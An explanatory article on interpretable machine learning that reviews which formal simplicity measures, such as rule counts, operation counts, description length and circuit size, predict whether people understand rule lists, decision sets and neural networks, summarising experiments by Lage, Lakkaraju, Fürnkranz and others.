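# Which formal measures of simplicity predict whether people understand a model

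## What "simple" and "understood" mean here

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of computer science that tries to build models people can understand, or to explain models they cannot. A model here is a procedure, fitted to data by a computer, that turns inputs into an output such as a credit decision, a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. Testing whether people understand a model takes volunteers and careful questions, so researchers tend to count something instead, often the model's rules or variables, and treat a low count as a sign that people will understand it. Such a count is a simplicity measure, which is a number that anyone can compute from the model or its explanation alone and that serves as a proxy for how understandable it is.

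Models with low counts can take much longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. One method, which searches for the smallest decision tree that still predicts well, took up to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary tree-building. They used tree size and similar counts as stand-ins for interpretability and did not try to score interpretability itself, because the field has no agreed way to measure it and no consistent way to compare it across kinds of model.

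### One loan policy written three ways

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant has a steady income, a clean payment record and a guarantor, and lends to anyone who has at least two of these. A programmer can write that policy as a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed:

1. If the applicant has a steady income and a clean record, approve.
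2. Otherwise, if she has a steady income and a guarantor, approve.
3. Otherwise, if she has a clean record and a guarantor, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The same policy can be written as a decision tree, which is a diagram of branching questions. The first question is about income and the second is about the payment record. If both answers are yes, the bank approves; if both are no, it refuses; if they differ, it approves only applicants with a guarantor. The full tree has five question boxes and six endpoints. The programmer could instead use a weighted sum, with 0.37 points for income, 0.41 for a clean record, 0.35 for a guarantor, and approval at 0.70 or above. Any two of those numbers add up to more than 0.70, but no single one reaches it, so all the versions agree on each of the eight possible applicants.

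| Form | Rules | Input variables | Operations per applicant (average) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 16 |
| Decision tree | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 27 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 3 | 3 | 128 |

In the tree, a rule is one route from the first question to an endpoint. An operation is one check of a condition, one addition or one comparison with the cut-off. The average number of operations assumes that the eight kinds of applicant are equally common and that the reader drops a rule as soon as one of its conditions fails. The rule list needs four bits per rule, three to mark which facts the rule mentions and one for the decision. The tree needs three bits for each question and two for each endpoint. The sum contains four decimal numbers, each of which takes 32 bits in a standard computer format.

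So the sum has the fewest rules, the tree needs the fewest operations and the rule list takes the fewest bits, while all three use the same number of variables. The ranking by bits can easily change. If the sum gave one point per fact and used a cut-off of two, it would make the same decisions, and at two bits per number it would take only 8 bits, the fewest of the three. Description length always depends on the language used to write the model down.

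### What researchers count

Rule count is the number of if-then rules in a rule list or a decision set, which is a collection of independent rules that a reader can consider one at a time. Input variables are the quantities a model receives, such as income or floor area. They are called features in much of the literature, but neural-network researchers use that word for something else. Operation count is the number of arithmetic or logical steps between an input and the output. Description length is the number of bits or symbols needed to state the model in a chosen language.

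A cognitive chunk is a combination of conditions that a reader can hold in mind as one item. Chunks matter because working memory is small. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) pointed out that people's chunks depend on their experience. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases, while a layperson sees them as two separate items. A chunk count is therefore an awkward measure of simplicity, because it depends partly on the reader.

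Neural networks have to be measured with other counts, because their parts come without labels. A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually passes the total through a simple function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A neuron's activation is the value it takes on a particular input. A learned feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers take to stand for a concept. In superposition, a network stores more learned features than it has neurons, each as a pattern spread over several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important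 and dropped the rest. When each was absent from nine inputs in ten, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them.

Rarity makes the code readable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It places red, green and blue at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on zero, with red at (1, 0). A dark red made of one third red alone lands at (1/3, 0), but so does a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue, so the point alone can't distinguish them. If each colour can use at most two of the three primaries, each point has only one reading, though this rules out salmon. The limit on active features makes the code unambiguous whether or not humans can make sense of the features.

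Researchers disagree about how much real language models rely on superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the earlier impression of tangled neurons to faulty architectures and weak tools, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one modern language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This dispute affects every count below, because each one requires choosing a unit to count.

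The most common count is L0, the number of nonzero entries in a list of numbers. For a network's weights, L0 is the number of connections. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first one's activations as a few learned features from a large dictionary. For an SAE's output, L0 is the number of features active on one input.

"Sparse" means mostly zero, but researchers apply the word to different things. Activation sparsity means that each learned feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are zero, which implies circuit sparsity if the network's own neurons and internal channels count as the features. Weight sparsity does not imply activation sparsity, because a neuron with only two incoming connections can still fire on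 every input. Features that are rarely active can also have many connections.

A model can also be "sparser" in the share of neurons it needs while needing a larger number of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A person inspecting the neurons that the largest model needs would therefore have more to examine, despite the smaller share.

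A circuit is the part of a network, given as nodes and edges, that researchers say carries out one task. Circuit size can mean the number of nodes or the number of edges. Even the node count hides a convention: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, treat the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes. To test a circuit they use ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero or, in their main experiments, with its average. Take the input "The parents", where the model should prefer "are" to "is", and let M be the size of that preference in the whole model, E its size with everything ablated, and C its size with everything outside the circuit ablated. Then

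faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E).

If M is 4.5, E is 0.5 and C is 4.1, the circuit scores 0.9. Arora and colleagues also run the reverse test, where they ablate the circuit and keep the rest, and the same ratio should fall to about zero.

In its general sense, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. The ratio measures only part of that. It can show that about two hundred neurons are enough for the model to still get the verb right, but it doesn't test the researcher's explanation of what those neurons do.

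### What people can do with a model

The outcome researchers discuss most is simulation, in which a person sees an input and works out the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Simulatability is how well people can do this in reasonable time. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described a model as fully understood if a person could step through every calculation, given the input and the model's parameters. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that human limits restrict the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude.

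Lipton also noticed that the idea has two parts, the total size of a model and the work behind a single prediction, which can grow at very different rates. A full decision tree ten questions deep has 1,023 questions, but any one decision uses only ten of them. A neural network with three inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output has eleven adjustable numbers, and one prediction takes about eighteen steps of arithmetic. This sort of case is behind Lipton's remark that deep trees, unwieldy rule lists and linear models with very many variables could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The remark looks right for a reader who has to take in the whole model, but the big tree is probably still easier for someone who only needs one decision, since each of its steps is a look-up. Lipton offered an argument but no experiment, so the remark doesn't establish how well people actually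 understand these models.

Studies score simulation in different ways. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and cited earlier work on linear models that measured the distance between a person's estimate and the true output. Someone whose estimates are always slightly off does well on distance but can fail every question that requires the exact output. People can also simulate a model with very little understanding of it. For example, anyone with a calculator can work out a weighted sum of inputs labelled x1 to x5. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

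In a counterfactual task, a person says how the output changes when part of the input changes. For example, the bank has refused an applicant who has only a steady income, and the person must say whether it would still refuse her if she found a guarantor. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe the reverse task, where the person says what to change to get a desired output. Response time, which is how long an answer takes, is hard to interpret even though it is easy to record. A slow answer may reflect confusion or care, and speed matters far more at a hospital bedside than to a scientist who has days to answer.

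Error detection means noticing that the model is wrong, which requires knowledge from outside the model. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, they would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. A reader who did not know that asthma is dangerous could simulate the model perfectly and still not notice the problem.

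Perceived plausibility is how convincing or good an explanation seems. Experimenters usually measure it with ratings or by asking people to choose the better of two explanations. It is the least reliable outcome for judging faithfulness. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" responses using the standard analysis of the time. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) draw a parallel with AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where they report that several popular methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

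Prediction on new kinds of input is more demanding than simulation on familiar ones. Arora and colleagues tested their subject-verb circuits on new sentences, but these came from the same four templates as the sentences used to find the circuits. Success on them does not show what the model will do with a question, a list or a sentence in dialect.

The predictor can be a language model instead of a person. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons. Using them, the judge was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made a neuron fire. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information, but weaker evidence that people could use them, because a language model can easily keep track of a long description and a person may not.

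### Tests with people and tests without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and measures whether they find more errors or discriminate less. The fair baseline is how much explanations written by other humans help. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Its methods include simulation, counterfactual tasks and choices between two explanations. Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal proxy, such as the depth of a tree.

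Most simplicity measures are used in functionally grounded evaluation, which doesn't involve human subjects. A typical result is that a new method yields a sparser model at the same accuracy. Whether this matters depends on whether sparser models of this kind are easier to understand, which further optimisation cannot show without testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think such evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure, though they also accept it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They also ask how to compare a model that is sparse in its input variables with one that is sparse in prototypes, the stored typical cases to which some models compare each new one. Both may have a count of five, but five variables and five prototypes are not directly comparable.

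Validation on one task may not carry over to another, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list how well stand-ins match real applications as an open problem. They also suspect that the reader's background matters, and suggest that experts in a field may prefer a somewhat larger model to a small one because it confirms what they already know.

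## Rule sets: the effect of length and of new concepts

A decision set can be complex because it has many rules, long rules, repeated conditions, or concepts that the reader has to learn first. Researchers who train such a model can penalise any of these, but penalties tend to reduce accuracy, so it helps to know which kinds of complexity people struggle with. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote decision sets by hand, made them more complex in one respect at a time, and timed people using them.

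### Experiments with imaginary aliens

Participants read that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and learned what each one liked to eat. Each question gave three observations about one alien, for example that it was laughing or that it was the weekend. The same screen showed a decision set of the alien's preferences and a short dictionary of food groups, in which bagels, rice and pasta counted as grains. Other participants saw a medical version, with symptoms as the observations and drugs in place of foods. Lage and colleagues chose aliens because people have no prior beliefs about what an alien should eat or how to treat its illnesses. Every question involved a new alien, so that participants couldn't reuse what they had learned about an earlier one.

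Each participant did three tasks. In simulation, they chose a food or drug that fitted the decision set. In verification, they saw a recommendation and said whether it agreed with the decision set. In the counterfactual task, they also saw a change to one observation, such as "anxious" in place of "hoarse", and said whether the change would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good.

Each domain had three experiments. The size experiment used sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the output of each line. Lage and colleagues lengthened the outputs because people can skim a line's conditions for the relevant words but have to read its output in full. They expected size to matter partly because Jacob Feldman had found that people have more trouble learning concepts with longer logical formulas. The chunk experiment used 1, 3 or 5 cognitive chunks, which were either written out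 wherever they occurred or defined once and then referred to by name. The repetition experiment varied how often the observed conditions appeared in the set, from 2 to 5 times.

A chunk in these experiments is a clause that can recur in the decision set, such as "coughing or checking the news". Chunks are therefore easy to count, but the count includes every clause that readers could treat as one item, whether or not they did. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same work, adds that every question in the chunk experiment required all the chunks, so participants could not skip any.

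Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second. The researchers kept only those who got a full set of three practice questions right within two attempts, then dropped six more who took over five minutes on a single question. That left 52 to 70 people per experiment, or 367 of the 900 recruited. The practice test presumably removed people who were clicking through for the money, but it also removed people who found the logic hard. The results therefore describe readers who were already fairly comfortable with if-then rules.

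### What slowed people down

Lage and colleagues estimated how many seconds each extra line, term, chunk or repetition added to response times, counting only correct answers. The totals below are those estimates multiplied by the ranges they tested. They recorded difficulty on a scale from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard to use).

| Change to the decision set | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food | Extra difficulty, medicine | Extra difficulty, food |
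|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 chunks | 24 | 24 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Chunks named instead of written out | 13 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 to 10 lines | 9 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 5 output terms | 7 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 to 5 repetitions | 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Chunks added the most time, followed by size and then repetition. After a correction for the number of tests, the number of chunks and whether they were named had statistically significant effects on time in both domains, while repetition had no significant effect in either. The numbers of lines and output terms had significant effects in only one domain. Lage and colleagues write that this was the food domain, but their table of coefficients lists the stronger results under medicine.

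The ranking depends on what readers had to do with the extra material. An extra chunk added about six seconds and an extra line about one. Participants had to work through every chunk, but they could dismiss most lines at a glance once they saw that the conditions didn't apply. In this experiment, the line count mostly measures search time, while the chunk count is closer to the number of reasoning steps. A ten-line set in which every line affected the answer might well have taken much longer.

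Earlier experiments by the same group, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), give another reason for caution. They tested only verification, with 100 recruits per experiment and sets of 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds with food and 3.3 with medicine, about three times as much as in the later study. Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added about 30 seconds with food and 26 with medicine, while going from 1 chunk to 5 added 34 and 18, so lines had the larger effect in the medical version. Repetition again added much less time, eight to ten seconds across its whole range. There is decent evidence, then, that repeated terms matter less than extra lines or chunks, but whether lines or chunks matter more seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

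Complexity had little effect on how often people answered correctly, and in the 2019 experiments none of the changes to the decision sets had a significant effect. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, since people who are trying hard to be accurate will take longer over a difficult question. Their pilot studies support this explanation, because participants under a time limit made many more mistakes and preferred guessing to leaving a question blank. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy in the medical domain fell with the number of lines but rose with the number of chunks. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully.

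The task mattered more than the decision set. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer. In the size experiments, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were roughly a fifth to a quarter of the odds in simulation. If people got 95 percent of simulation questions right, they would get about 80 percent of counterfactual ones right, compared with 50 percent from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Lage and colleagues think people probably simulate the model first and then make the extra comparison. Since the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in all three tasks, they suggest future studies could save money by testing simulation alone. That seems reasonable for tasks that consist of following the rules, but none of the three required anyone to notice that a rule was wrong.

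Ratings of difficulty mostly followed response time, but this may not mean that researchers could just ask people how hard a model is to use. Lage and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match. Participants earned a flat three dollars for a session that averaged about 19 minutes, so a slow question lowered their hourly pay, which may be part of why they disliked it.

### One set of rules per condition

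Lage and colleagues wrote only one decision set for each combination of levels, such as five lines and two output terms. They used each set once per task, with the words shuffled, so any quirk in its logic affects the estimate for the whole condition. The food and medicine versions also had identical logical structures. The agreement between their trends therefore shows that the wording and apparent stakes made little difference, but it is not independent evidence that the ranking would hold for other rules, such as those an algorithm learns from real data.

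Layout can matter as much as any of these counts. Lage and colleagues fixed their layout after pilot studies in which the position, colour and phrasing of the rules all affected speed and accuracy. In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) changed only the layout, so the number of rules, conditions and variables stayed the same. They recruited 338 people to read 18 rules about eight input variables, which they had renamed after minerals because pilot participants could guess the answers from what they knew about diabetes. When the rules appeared as ordinary text, people took over 40 seconds on average to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a description. When each variable had its own column, they took about 18 seconds less. Accuracy was close to 100 percent with both layouts.

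Using aliens removes differences in what participants already know, which makes the comparison between decision sets cleaner, but it also removes the expertise that lets a doctor read several conditions as one chunk or stop at a rule that contradicts her training. Lage and colleagues say later work has to connect their tasks to real ones, such as finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

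### Why naming a concept did not help

Lage and colleagues expected names to save time, and found that they cost 8 to 13 seconds. The following rules use a concept from one of Narayanan and colleagues' examples, in which an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". With the chunk written out, the set has three lines:

1. If (checking the news or coughing) and weekend, then fruit and grains.
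2. If (checking the news or coughing) and snowing, then dairy.
3. If laughing and rainy, then vegetables.

With the chunk named, it has four:

1. "Windy" means checking the news or coughing.
2. If windy and weekend, then fruit and grains.
3. If windy and snowing, then dairy.
4. If laughing and rainy, then vegetables.

Suppose the alien is coughing and it is the weekend. In the three-line version, the reader finds "coughing" in the first line, sees that the bracket is true, and remembers that result while she checks "weekend". The answer is at the end of the same line. In the four-line version, she also has one result to remember, that the alien is windy, but she has to carry it to another line under a name she has just learned. The difference grows with the number of chunks. Someone who works through five definitions from the top has five results to remember when she reaches the rules, while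 a reader of the written-out version can evaluate each bracket in place and then forget it.

Naming doesn't shorten the text here either. The written-out version contains eight terms, and the named version contains nine if the word being defined counts as one. In general, a chunk of k conditions that occurs n times takes kn terms when written out and k + n + 1 terms when named, so naming makes the rule set shorter only if (k − 1)(n − 1) is greater than 2. A chunk of two conditions has to occur at least four times. In the 2019 experiments, each named chunk occurred twice after its definition, so only a chunk of four or more conditions would have made the text shorter.

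Names also add lines, because each one needs a definition. The sets in the chunk experiment had three chunks on average. In the size experiment, each line added about one second, so three definitions would explain only about three of the 8 to 13 seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may make a set harder to scan, or that people would rather resolve one long line than two short ones.

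The expectation that names would help came from research on working memory, the store that holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can hold about seven items there, and that an item can be a chunk made of smaller parts. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA than one by one. Later estimates are mostly lower. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues that the real limit is three to five chunks.

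Researchers still dispute the capacity of working memory, partly because they disagree about what to count. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a test that usually gives a capacity of about four with one that usually gives about six. When they showed the pictures in the first test only briefly, the two tests' estimates differed by one unit. They think both tests measure the same capacity, and that following the first test's procedure takes up one unit. If that is right, a person following rules may have less capacity left for intermediate results than either estimate.

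None of these numbers is a maximum length for a decision set, because the rules stay on the screen. A reader who forgets something can look it up again, so the limit adds time instead of causing a wrong answer. Lage and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although they did not record where people looked.

Research on chunking may also explain why "windy" didn't help. In *How does chunking help working memory*, Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019) had people learn short word lists and then remember two lists at once. People recalled an unfamiliar list better when the other list was one they had already learned. Thalmann and colleagues conclude that a person retrieves a compact version of the chunk from long-term memory and replaces the separate parts with it, which frees up space in working memory. CIA works as a chunk because people already know it. Participants in the decision-set experiments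 had no such memory of "windy", and the word's ordinary meaning, which is unrelated to coughing, may even have interfered.

These experiments therefore provide little evidence about names that readers already know, such as "obese" for a body mass index of 30 or more. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster, and they recommend testing whether the penalty persists when a concept is familiar or occurs more often. For now, a researcher who replaces long conditions with invented names can't assume that the shorter lines are quicker to read.

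### The hidden conditions in a rule list

Each rule in a rule list applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers, which a simple count of conditions leaves out. The bank's rule list in the loan example ends with "Otherwise, refuse", which contains no conditions but applies only to people who matched none of the three rules above it. To work out exactly whom the eighth rule of a longer list covers, a reader has to apply its conditions and also exclude everyone covered by rules 1 to 7.

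To include this hidden work, *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines the length of a rule in a list as its own number of conditions plus those of every rule before it. If each rule has two conditions, the eighth has a length of 16. In a list of n rules with k conditions each, the average length is k(n + 1)/2, which is 9 for eight rules of two conditions.

Counting the conditions in earlier rules can reverse a comparison between a decision set and a rule list. Lakkaraju and colleagues print one of each, learned by two algorithms from the same medical records. The set has seven rules with 18 conditions in total, or about 2.6 per rule. The list has six rules and a final "else", with ten conditions in total, or about 1.7 per rule, so it is simpler by the ordinary count. But its average rises to 6.7 when the earlier conditions are included. Its third rule, for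 instance, predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. The rule doesn't apply to anyone at risk of depression, or to smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, because earlier rules already cover them.

The cumulative count probably exaggerates the work of following a single patient through the list, because the reader can dismiss a rule as soon as one condition fails and then forget it. The count better matches the work of finding what all the patients in one category have in common, which requires the negations.

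A list can also make a decision seem to depend on more conditions than it does. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 paper by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, gives a list of five rules in which the rule that decides one case has five conditions. Two of them are enough to determine the answer, because if any of the other three fails, a different rule gives the same answer. The reader can discover this only by comparing the rules.

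Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their models on 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a rule list for diagnosing diseases, and answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. Each also wrote two descriptions of the patients with a given disease.

| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
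| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The gap is much wider for descriptions, as one would expect if the hidden negations cause the trouble. The students' mistakes also suggest this cause. Those with a rule list often ignored the earlier rules or described one disease in terms of another, for example by writing that a patient without lung cancer is likely to have depression. However, the time and word counts for lists are uncertain because they include only correct descriptions, of which there were about eight if the students were split evenly between the two models.

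A bigger problem is that the decision set and the list contained different rules, because different algorithms produced them. They had similar numbers of rules, 12 and 11, but the list had none for two rare blood cancers. To isolate the effect of the word "else", the study would have had to show both groups the same policy, written as a set for one and as a list for the other. The study is still good evidence that people find it hard to describe a category from a rule list, but weaker evidence about how much of that difficulty comes from the order of the rules.

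Decision sets also involve steps that the listed rules don't show. When no rule matches a patient, the model gives a default answer, and when several match, it breaks the tie by how well each rule performed in training. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' study, 14 to 22 percent of cases required one or the other, so a reader could not simulate the model in those cases from the rules alone.

Their training method keeps ties rare by penalising overlap, meaning cases that satisfy two rules. It also rewards accuracy, few rules, few conditions, and at least one rule for every category. Lage and colleagues treat low overlap as equivalent to low repetition, and infer from their own results that researchers might do better to focus on length and new concepts. But either can occur without the other. Two rules that both mention smokers never overlap if one requires an age of 60 or over and the other an age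 under 60. A rule about smoking and a rule about blood pressure share no terms, yet both can apply to the same patient and give different answers. So the finding that repetition adds little time doesn't show that overlap is harmless.

When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the rewards for brevity, the average rule in the medical set grew from 3.2 conditions to 6.9 and the number of rules from 12 to 14. The model's score for telling the diseases apart rose from 61.2 to 63.6, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The researchers showed the students only the short version, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have done worse with the longer, more accurate one.

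## Studies that favour longer models

The decision-set experiments measured how well people apply rules that they have no reason to believe or doubt. In practice, people also have to decide whether to accept a model, and a rule that is easy to apply can still be unconvincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) therefore distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. It defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, which is close to simulatability, and as more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation.

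A model that always predicts the most common category is about as easy to understand as a model can be, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation. A plausible model also has to fit what people already know. The rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but obviously wrong. Even a model that fits experience may not be enough. "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is simple and often right, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who asked for the reasons for a forecast.

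### Short and long rules for the same mushrooms

Fürnkranz and colleagues give an example in which a learning algorithm, run with two different scoring formulas, produced two rule lists for recognising the poisonous mushrooms in a standard dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. The first list has 11 rules and 13 conditions, and most of its rules test a single property. A foul smell alone picks out 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The second list has 7 rules and 35 conditions. Its first rule covers 2,192 mushrooms and requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Both lists cover all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The second list is simpler by rule count but much more complex by condition count, and Fürnkranz and colleagues think it looks more convincing.

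They connect this impression to a distinction the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski drew in 1983. A discriminative rule gives just enough information to tell one category from the others, such as the trunk for elephants. A characteristic rule lists what members of the category have in common, such as tusks, big ears and grey skin. The trunk is enough for sorting animals, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn more from the list.

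Fürnkranz and colleagues showed pairs of rules to workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that applied to a similar number of cases. Workers said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers defined "plausible" with dictionary phrases such as "seeming reasonable or probable" and told workers that they didn't need to check the facts. They chose topics that lay people could follow but not easily judge. Workers also had to pass a quiz in which some pairs contained the same conditions in a different order, so the right answer was no preference.

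The table gives the correlation between rule length and plausibility as Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means workers tended to prefer the longer rule. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if length made no difference.

| Dataset | What the rules predict | Pairs | Judgments | τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Risk of road accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
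| Quality | Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Movies | Whether a film has good or bad ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushroom | Whether a mushroom is edible | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

Workers did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four domains, and in two of them they tended to prefer longer ones. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules. The analysis treats the 250 judgments as independent, although there were 25 for each pair, so the p-value probably overstates how well the result would hold for other mushroom rules.

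The rules in a pair also differed in content. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. A worker who doubts that smell is a safe guide would choose the long rule whatever its length. The experiment shows that being short doesn't guarantee that a rule is plausible, but it can't show how much more plausible a given rule becomes as it gets longer.

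### Why an extra condition can be convincing

The best-known psychological explanation comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so this answer can't be more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and Tversky and Kahneman thought people make it because they judge probability by resemblance.

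The fallacy doesn't carry over directly to rules, because an extra condition in the "if" part makes a rule apply to fewer cases. If all English-language films are bad, then all English-language films from 2010 are bad, but the second rule could be true even if the first were false. Someone who thinks the longer rule is more likely to be true may therefore be right, but would be wrong to think that it also applies to more films.

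Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that some workers thought each added condition made a rule cover more cases, because "and" is ambiguous in ordinary English. A person who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only the colleagues who are also friends. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with extra quiz questions, in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. Among workers who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03) but only weakened for mushrooms (from 0.37 to 0.28).

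This is some evidence that misreading "and" contributed to the preference. However, the harder quiz also changed who took part. The failure rate rose from 11 to 31 percent for cities and from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms, so the second group may have contained more careful readers.

A further experiment showed workers how often each rule was right. One pair of film rules was:

1. If the film is in English, it has bad ratings.
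2. If the film is in English and came out in 2010, it has bad ratings.

The shorter rule matched 995 films and was right about 518 (52 percent), while the longer rule matched only 55 and was right about 29 (53 percent). The extra condition removed about 94 percent of the films and raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. But a reader who looks only at the percentages would find the longer rule slightly more convincing. Across all 32 pairs of film rules, the workers' preferences followed the success rate (τ = 0.24) and had no significant relation to the number of films. When workers didn't see these figures, neither mattered. Since an algorithm can often raise a rule's success rate by adding conditions until few cases are left, showing percentages may lead readers to prefer long rules that rest on little data.

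Conditions also differ in how important they seem. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other workers rate the relevance of individual conditions or properties. For cities, workers tended to prefer the rule with the most relevant single condition (τ = 0.31). For mushrooms, a rule's plausibility correlated positively with the highest relevance among its conditions (0.27) but slightly negatively with their average relevance (−0.11). One highly relevant condition may be enough to make a rule convincing, which would favour long rules because they have more chances to include one.

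Familiar terms might help for a similar reason. When people compare two things they know little about, they often assume that the one they recognise ranks higher, which is why many Westerners guess that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing. To estimate familiarity, the researchers computed the PageRank of the Wikipedia article on each condition. PageRank measures how central a page is in a network of links. It didn't correlate significantly with plausibility in any of the three datasets they tested, and for films the correlation was the opposite of what the idea predicts. PageRank may be a poor measure of what workers recognised, so the test neither supports nor refutes the idea.

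Rules of the same length can also differ in plausibility. In earlier work by Paulheim, people tended to trust a rule more if its conditions belonged together. They would more readily accept that a city has a high quality of living because it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers than because it is a European capital of culture where many airlines were founded. Both rules have two conditions, so counting conditions can't distinguish them.

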